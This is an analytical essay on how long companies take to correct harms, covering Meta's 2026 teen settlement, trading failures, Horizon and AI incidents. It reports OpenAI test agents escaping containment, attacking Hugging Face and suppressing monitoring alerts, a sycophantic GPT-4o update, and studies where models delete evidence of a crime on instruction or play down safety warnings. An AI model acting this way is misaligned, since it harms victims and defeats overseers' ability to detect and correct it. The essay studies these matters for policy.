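The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift
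- no notifications from 10pm to 7am or during school hours
- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed that is not personalized
- an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours, which made its terms enforceable in court. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness but can otherwise ignore the auditor's recommendations. The auditor must publish summaries of its reports, but the full reports will apparently be confidential.

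#### The terms that depend on rivals

If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, the daily limit falls to 60 minutes per app, with a cap of two hours across Meta's apps. The night block widens to 10pm to 7am, and the time limits last ten years instead of five. The states collect the extra $5 billion only if the most profitable rivals also take on comparable payments, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), a detailed marketing-press reading of the agreement.

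Meta argues in *Our Agreement With US State Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. That is plausible, and if it is true, a rule for the whole industry would protect teenagers better and also keep Meta from losing them to TikTok. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since made a similar deal with Alabama, which gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle.

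### Why defaults matter

Instagram already offered an optional daily limit, but reportedly only 1.1% of teenagers had used it, or 11 out of 1,000. A limit that is on by default uses almost the same software, but if the parents of 300 out of 1,000 teenagers lifted it, the other 700 would still have it.

Optional tools also make a company look more responsive than it is. At the trial, the states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that prompted teenagers to close the app, even though very few teenagers used it.

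The settlement limits teenagers' time by default but does not change the default ranking. They will still get the personalized feed and autoplay unless they or their parents switch them off, according to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026). Meta must offer the chronological feed every 90 days without favouring either answer, so more than 1.1% may choose it. But for most teenagers the optimizer will probably run as before, for up to two hours a day. Béjar compared this to rationing cigarettes. The settlement also does not address infinite scroll.

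Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes also do not count towards the limit, which gives Meta a reason to promote longer videos. The limits work only if Meta knows who is a teenager. In the first year, its age-checking tools may mistake up to 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and those users would escape the restrictions.

By mid-November 2026 Meta had begun to carry out parts of the agreement. Business Today's *Instagram to use AI to catch teens posing as adults* reports that on 9 November Meta announced it was extending its AI age checks on Instagram worldwide, and that American parents would receive notices about teenagers' accounts that month. In late October the states were still working out which filters Meta should block, according to KJZZ's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026). The chronological feed option is due in late December and the time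 limits in late February.

Meta settled with two teenage claimants in October, but thousands of lawsuits against social media companies are pending, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

### How much of the delay was engineering?

Very little of the delay was engineering time, because Instagram had already built or tested much of what it agreed to in 2026:

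| Change | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Instagram's standard feed until 2016, and an option again from 2022 |
| Hidden like counts | Instagram ran tests in 2019 and offered the option from 2021 |
| Ban on cosmetic surgery filters | Meta imposed a temporary ban in 2019 |
| Daily time limit | Instagram offered an optional reminder from 2018 |

The states' 2023 complaint alleges that Zuckerberg rejected a permanent ban on the filters in 2020, saying that people wanted them and that he had seen no data showing harm. Reliable age checks are a harder technical problem, and the settlement allows a year or more for them.

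Counting from October 2019, the delay divides as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Meta keeps its findings private | October 2019 to September 2021 | 23 months |
| Meta, researchers and the states dispute them | September 2021 to August 2026 | 59 months |
| Meta changes its apps | August 2026 to February 2027 | 6 months |

If Meta meets the February deadline, the changes will have taken six months, or about 7% of the 88 months. The engineering alone may take less time, since the six months also cover legal and administrative work.

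### The four dates

The company first knew of the harm in 2019, or in 2020 if one counts from the presentation to Zuckerberg. But public evidence had appeared in 2017, when Britain's Royal Society for Public Health published a survey in which 1,479 people aged 14 to 24 rated Instagram the worst of five platforms for their mental health. Under the rule used for tobacco, the period of secrecy therefore counts as zero, and the 23 months before the leak become part of a contest of almost seven years. The leak still mattered, because the attorneys general announced their investigation of Instagram two months later.

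The forcing event was probably the Oakland trial in August 2026, although the March verdicts and the threat of new laws in California may have contributed. The effective remedy has no date yet. The earliest plausible date is February 2027, which would make the lag about seven years, but that date will count only if Meta enforces the limits or teenagers' use falls substantially.

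## How quickly have automated systems done harm, and how quickly were they stopped?

Some automated systems were stopped within an hour of starting to do harm, while others did harm for years. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 before it shut off its faulty software. From 1999, the British Post Office prosecuted innocent people because of errors in its Horizon accounting system, and Parliament did not quash most of the convictions until 2024. Instagram's feed falls between these two cases, at about seven years.

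The times below run from the start of the harm, because an automated system can do most of its damage before anyone at the firm knows about it.

| System | Who noticed first | Who could stop it | Time until stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Traders and exchanges | Exchanges | About half an hour |
| Knight's trading software, 2012 | Knight's staff | Knight | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some testers, then users | OpenAI | 5 days |
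| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI | 12 days |
| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | People in the photos | X and xAI | 16 days, and only in part |
| Horizon, from 1999 | Branch managers | The Post Office | About 16 years |

### Trading errors

Knight Capital started using new software on 1 August 2012 to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician had failed to copy it to one of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disabled that function. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

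Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw unwanted shares accumulating as soon as trading began. They had no procedure for disconnecting the system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old program on those servers too.

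An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were piling up, but exceeding it did not block further orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. At a steady pace, that is about $2.5 million a second in total, so an enforced limit would have cut off the orders in less than a second.

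The SEC already had a rule requiring controls of this kind. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software, enforced limits and responded to incidents. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, which had nearly bankrupted Knight within days.

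#### The Flash Crash and circuit breakers

On 6 May 2010, in an already nervous market, an investment firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. Disruption spread to other markets within minutes, according to *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* says the Dow Jones index fell 1,000 points in 20 minutes.

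An automatic safeguard helped to stop the fall. At about 2:45pm it paused trading in the contracts on the Chicago exchange for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about 3pm. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too quickly. The United States had one for the whole stock market, but the Flash Crash did not trigger it. In June 2010, about five weeks after the crash, regulators began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, and in September they began a trial of clearer rules for cancelling trades (WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*). The new circuit breakers stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

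An improved version began in 2013 and became permanent in 2019. It allows trades only within a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

Circuit breakers halted trading nearly 1,300 times on 24 August 2015, and the halts made some funds harder to price. Circuit breakers limit how far prices move but don't cap one firm's losses, so Knight still needed its own limits.

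Circuit breakers have the advantage of working before anyone knows the cause of a crash. The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the Flash Crash (SEC, 2010) and their main report almost five months after it. An industry analyst then told WatersTechnology that there had been no market manipulation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders, although economists still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

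### A flattering chatbot

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear, praised bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company released it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that decision as "the wrong call".

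By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day. Because OpenAI still had the old version, it could restore it before it fully understood the fault. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to delay a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users in trials liked the model.

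Other alleged harms from ChatGPT took longer to reach a court. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. If the allegations are true, these harms are also harder to spot than the flattery, because a vulnerable person in a private conversation may not know that others have had similar ones.

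### Sexualised images on X

On 29 December 2025 the social network X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to an analysis quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

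X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 14 January X added technical restrictions on undressing people. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after X added its restrictions, so the harm had not ended after 16 days.

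The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the first 11 days. It counted 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which implies about 3 million sexualised images overall, including an estimated 23,000 of children. Sampling error would usually shift the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as sexualised, especially as the centre used AI to help sort the images.

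The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and reached a more conservative figure of at least 1.8 million in nine days. By the centre's figures, each day of delay added about 270,000 images, so X could have prevented well over a million by switching off the feature on 2 January.

### The attack on Hugging Face

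In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission. The staff who later handled the first security incident did not understand how serious this was.
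- **5 July:** After the agents caused an outage in OpenAI's own systems, the company opened a security incident. It made repairs and then resumed the tests.
- **11–13 July:** The attack on Hugging Face, which had begun by about 8 July, reached its peak.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about OpenAI's own data.
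- **19 July:** A security alert about OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and blocked the test. It told the public the next day.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI began both of its investigations, on 5 and 19 July, because of trouble in its own systems. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company conceded some early signals could have led to a faster response.

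On 26 August OpenAI published its account alongside a report by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they could say a lot about the attack but much less about why nobody acted on the warning in May or how well OpenAI responded afterwards.

#### Training pauses

OpenAI also slowed the development of other models. It said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, a rival developer that had found similar breaches by its own models, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

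Despite these pauses, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around internet restrictions again on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and other work in which those models used tools. A pause can prevent harm while it lasts, but the developer chooses when to end it, and competitors may carry on in the meantime.

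#### Investigations and lawsuits

State officials started to act about six weeks after the attack, when Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By 30 September, a separate lawsuit had sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

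On 16 November California became the first state to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks. It called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices challenged in the suit. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and no court has tested the allegations yet.

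Much of California's complaint against OpenAI concerns records that only the company holds. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that relays NBC News, the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. The complaint also alleges unauthorized access to government databases containing sensitive health information.

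The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports, notified the affected organizations and cooperated constructively. The company's own records may also have gaps. The Associated Press reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

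### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a computer system that recorded sales and cash in British post offices. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of cash, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Software errors created some of these shortfalls when no cash was missing.

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving the Post Office's Horizon computer system. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of the cases. In 2025 a public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. It also found that staff at the Post Office and at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had known or should have known that the system could make errors.

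Subpostmasters noticed the shortfalls immediately, but each could see only one branch's accounts. The Post Office told some of them that nobody else was having problems. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and the records of known errors. From 2000, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so defendants needed evidence from the organizations that blamed them.

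*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009. In 2013 investigators hired by the Post Office reported software faults in its Horizon system. The Post Office had stopped bringing prosecutions based on Horizon by 2015, but it continued to defend the system in court. In December 2019, in a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, a judge ruled that Horizon's errors had caused shortfalls. The Post Office had agreed a few days earlier to pay them £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case.

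The courts then began quashing convictions one appeal at a time. They had cleared fewer than 100 people by January 2024, about three years after the first successful appeals. At that pace, clearing the remaining 800 or so would have taken about another 25 years.

That month the television channel ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the campaign. Within about ten days the government promised a new law, although the main facts had been public for years. Parliament passed it on 24 May 2024, quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards. The British government accepted that its law might also clear some guilty people. The prosecutions had lasted about 16 years, and many innocent people waited nearly a decade after they ended to clear their names.

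### Who bears the loss and who holds the records

Knight and the Post Office both ran faulty software. Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to act within the hour. The Post Office could collect money from subpostmasters when Horizon was wrong, and admitting the faults would have exposed it to claims. Part of the difference in how quickly they acted may also be due to how quickly the harm built up. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute and could not have continued for long, while Horizon's errors were spread over thousands of branches and many years.

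The response can be fast even when the operator loses no money. The Flash Crash hurt many scattered investors, but everyone in the market could see prices collapsing, and the Chicago exchange already had an automatic pause. GPT-4o's users were scattered too, but they could compare its answers in public, and OpenAI risked losing them as customers.

Grok fits the pattern less well. X and xAI could see the images as easily as everyone else, yet they took about three times as long to restrict the feature as OpenAI took to roll back GPT-4o. Switching the feature off was probably no harder than restoring an old model. The feature attracted users to X while harming the people in the photos, so a company that benefits from a fault may be slow to correct it even when the fault is easy to see.

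Hugging Face, the main victim of the attack, was a technology company with its own security staff and records, and it detected the attack within days. But only OpenAI had the records that showed what its agents had been doing since May. If the agents had instead done a little damage to each of several hundred small businesses, each business might have treated the damage as an isolated fault, as many subpostmasters did. Some of the incidents that OpenAI has reportedly not made public could be of this kind, and their lags may be much longer than 12 days.

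## Does the corporate record carry over to faster automated optimizers?

The corporate record probably carries over to automated systems whose harm is diffuse or visible only to the operator. It applies less well to obvious failures, which an operator can often reverse within days. Speed matters most when harm keeps growing while institutions deliberate, because the last few months of delay can then do as much damage as all the years before them.

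### How growth changes the cost of a lag

If a product does harm at a constant rate h, the total over a lag of L years is h × L, so a five-year lag does five times as much harm as a one-year lag. Suppose instead that the rate starts at h and doubles every d years. The total is then:

H = h × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. The table shows the total harm when the rate of harm doubles every four months, measured in years of harm at the starting rate. In the last column, the rate stops growing at 100 times its starting level.

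| Lag | Constant rate | Doubling every four months | Doubling, then levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 years | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 years | 5 | 15,800 | 330 |

Correcting a five-year harm four months sooner would prevent about 7% of the total damage if the damage accrued at a constant rate, but about half if the rate doubled every four months.

Four months is an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast harm from AI systems grows. Growth would also level off, because there are only so many users, computers and potential victims, and people start to defend themselves. Where it levels off makes an enormous difference, as the last two columns show. Instagram had already reached most American teenagers by the time Meta studied them, so a constant rate of harm fits it better than a doubling one. Companies are still adopting AI agents, so harm from agents could be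 at the start of the curve.

In the formula, harm is a running total that stops rising when the remedy arrives. That does not fit an irreversible event, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, where what matters is the chance that it happens before anyone acts. If the risk stays at 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of the event within five years is 0.05%. If the risk starts there but doubles every four months, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.0001 × 15,800), or about 79%. If it doubles at that rate but levels off at 100 times its starting value, the chance is about 3%.

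### Why long lags might carry over

Faster software does not make courts and legislatures work faster. California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. That was quick compared with asbestos litigation, but a remedy can come long after a lawsuit is filed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts answer legal questions about AI agents slowly and after the fact, if at all. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own technical system for governing agents, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the tobacco and asbestos cases support their claim that courts are slow.

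Epidemiology has not become faster. If a chatbot slightly raises the risk of depression, researchers still need hundreds of thousands of participants and have to wait for people to fall ill. By then the company may have replaced the model several times and can say the study describes an old product, as asbestos manufacturers could after improving their dust control.

It may also be hard to tell whose system did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they connect him to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest claim they followed instructions. A claimant has to connect each harmful action to a responsible person before a court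 can decide whether that person should pay. The daughters of women who took DES had a similar problem, although the pills came from a known list of manufacturers.

Operators also hold most of the evidence. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had a warning that nobody outside the company could have seen. State officials investigating the Hugging Face attack have had to ask OpenAI for information, including in a joint demand announced in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

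#### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could make institutions harder to correct even if no AI system rebels. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, people lose much of the bargaining power that this dependence gives them, and the institutions can drift away from what people want.

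The corporate cases give this argument some support. Wirecard's fraud ended partly because Pav Gill, an employee in its Singapore legal office, kept copies of its documents. If software had replaced that office, nobody there could have copied them. But the full argument concerns a future where AI has displaced most human labour, and even then people might keep control through votes, laws and ownership. The argument is better evidence about how correction lags could lengthen than about how long they are now.

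### Why correction might be faster

An operator that controls a system centrally can change every copy at once. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas asbestos insulation is still in British buildings decades after exposure began to fall. Software can also record its actions minute by minute, so investigators may not need to reconstruct events from a few surviving memos. A system that does a lot of harm quickly also tends to attract attention quickly, as Knight's trading program did.

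Each advantage has limits. A company cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are already on other people's computers. Logs help only if the operator keeps them and outsiders can read them. Harm that appears quickly gives an early warning only if somebody can recognize it as harm.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Central control speeds up intervention, which corresponds to the repair interval. For Instagram, even an instant repair would have shortened the lag by only 7%.

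#### Corrective feedback loops

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks that if AI systems began seeking power against their designers' wishes, people could contain many of the early failures. He expects these failures to prompt wider corrections, such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements and changes in the market. He points out that countries have limited technologies before, including human cloning and, after several accidents, nuclear power.

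He also describes several ways these feedback loops could fail. If capabilities improve very quickly, there is less time to learn from each incident. Safer systems may cost more or do less, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A developer may correct the behaviour it saw without correcting its cause. For example, if it penalizes a system for lying, the system may learn to avoid only the lies that the developer can detect. More capable systems might then cause fewer visible incidents, and people could mistake this for progress.

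Carlsmith was writing about systems more capable than those behind most of the 2026 incidents. But the repeat breach at OpenAI that September, after weeks of pauses and new safeguards, is at least consistent with his doubts. He compares the problem to climate change, where decades of warnings have not been enough.

OpenAI has argued that releasing AI widely gives society a chance to adapt. The Los Angeles Times quotes the company comparing AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison is fair, but society was slow to adopt seat belts. The United States required them in new cars from 1968, and no state required adults to wear them until 1984.

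#### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, cities could have banned leaded petrol fairly cheaply in 1925, but by 1970 oil refineries and most car engines had been designed around it.

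The second half of the dilemma can still apply to software, because code stays easy to rewrite but people's dependence on it is often hard to undo. GPT-4o's flattering update was only days old when OpenAI withdrew it, so hardly anyone had built a business around it. Instagram's ranking system had years of advertising revenue behind it, and Meta kept the system in the settlement. If companies hand important work to AI agents within a few months, they could become dependent on them before anyone has finished the first good study of the risks.

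### Language models in simulated firms

Companies already use language models to review documents and advise managers. If the models play down warnings, they could lengthen the secrecy interval without anyone intending it. Three studies published in 2026 tested how models behave in fictional companies.

#### Ambiguous safety warnings

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models as financial assistants at a maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from a company expert. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. Some models also received a paragraph that made profit their primary objective and warned them against both needless alarms and missed risks.

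Across 3,600 trials, the profit paragraph raised the share of responses that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without the paragraph and 60.5% with it. They still acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning.

A drop of that size matters more if a danger comes up repeatedly. Suppose the assistant receives three reports of it and decides independently each time whether to tell the board. The chance that the board hears about none of them rises from 1.7% (0.256³) to 6.2% (0.395³). Copies of the same model probably make similar mistakes, so the real chance could be higher in both cases.

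The study does not show that the models were wrong to keep quiet. In the injury document, there had been four incidents and the company's threshold for telling the board was five, although another policy called for reporting worrying trends. A sensible manager could have decided to tell the board or to wait. Every model raised the danger when it was unambiguous.

Profit may not be the cause, either. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to use sound business judgment raised acceptance by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.3 for profit, while a safety objective had almost no effect. So's interpretation is that sound judgment is another way of serving profit, but any general business instruction may make these models less cautious. The effect also varied widely by model, with two shifting by more than 15 points and three barely changing.

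#### Deleting evidence

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a much more extreme case, in which an AI agent monitors staff messages at a cryptocurrency firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive, and then writes that he is stuck and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive says he has taken care of the employee "permanently" and tells the agent to delete the man's messages.

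Sixteen models each faced this situation ten times. Twelve of them deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and the other four never did. The models suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, often after writing that it pointed to a crime. Only GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

These results are better evidence of obedience than of initiative, because the agent's instructions told it to delete suspicious messages to protect the firm from civil or criminal liability. The good results are also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.2 might behave differently in a real company. When Rivasseau asked it whether it was in a test, it said yes in seven out of ten runs, though the question itself may have prompted that answer.

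#### Teams of agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks involved a consultancy with clients such as a bank that wanted to increase its profits, and the clients' problems were based on real American enforcement cases. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

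With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met the business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Human raters scored 74 of the consultancy proposals for ethics from 0 to 1. The teams averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more tasks, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

The teams failed in ways familiar from large companies. Manager agents divided the work into narrow tasks, and the ethical constraints got lost. When some agents raised concerns, others stopped copying them on emails.

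The gap may not last. It almost disappeared with the newer Opus 4.5 in the consultancy and hospital tasks, although it persisted in the news task. OpenAI's models mostly did not show it, in one case because even the single agents scored badly on ethics. Companies cannot assume that a team of agents will behave as well as its members do individually, but better training seems to help.

### What would count as knowing?

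The correction lag starts when someone with the authority to change the product learns of the harm. If an AI assistant reads the evidence and decides that the board need not see it, the lag doesn't start, and the company would later appear to have corrected the harm quickly even if the evidence had been in its systems for years. It would be fairer to count from when the assistant first recorded the danger, because the company chose to put the assistant between the evidence and its managers.

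The law has not settled whether a company is treated as knowing what its AI agents learn. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, but an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case concerned what a chatbot told a customer, so it does not decide what a company knows. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already expect directors to try in good faith to maintain a system for reporting serious risks. A board that knowingly let software filter out warnings could violate that rule.

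AI could make legal discovery much more productive. Agents that write down why they ignored a risk might leave clearer evidence than a tobacco executive who had taken legal advice, although a model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its decision. AI could also speed up reading the evidence. With each reading one page a second, 100 copies of a program could read all 35 million pages of Minnesota's tobacco documents in about four days, whereas the court expected a team of lawyers to need years to read a quarter of them.

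But the records have to survive. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by 4 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion. Federal courts can impose their harshest penalties for lost electronic records only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of them. If an agent deletes its own logs, a claimant may struggle to show that anyone at the company intended the deletion. This is a realistic worry, since California's complaint says OpenAI found that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. The Associated Press reports that the complaint also cites later OpenAI research that found models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

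People can still conceal things without AI's help. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. The state would have to prove that in court, probably with the company's own documents.

### Which measures would shorten which interval?

Many proposed measures target secrecy, so they would do little about a harm that is already public. The table shows which interval each measure would mainly shorten.

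| Measure | Interval | Current legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Secrecy | In force in California and the EU, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | Secrecy | Partial protection in California and the EU |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Secrecy and contest | Mostly voluntary |
| Log retention | Contest | EU duty for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 |
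| Automatic limits | Repair | Compulsory in American share trading, with few equivalents for AI |
| Liability | Contest | General law applies, and new EU rules start in December 2026 |

#### Incident reports

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

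The exact deadline matters less than what counts as an incident. Even if the rate of harm doubles every four months, waiting 15 days instead of three lets it grow by only about 7%. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, though it also counts some kinds of deception by a model. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. The EU's rules mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a research model that has never left the laboratory.

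Companies object that reporting rules produce paperwork about trivial events and could reveal weaknesses to attackers. California keeps the individual reports confidential, which addresses the concern about attackers but leaves the public dependent on summaries. A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems, much as the threat of lawsuits discouraged tobacco companies' research. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

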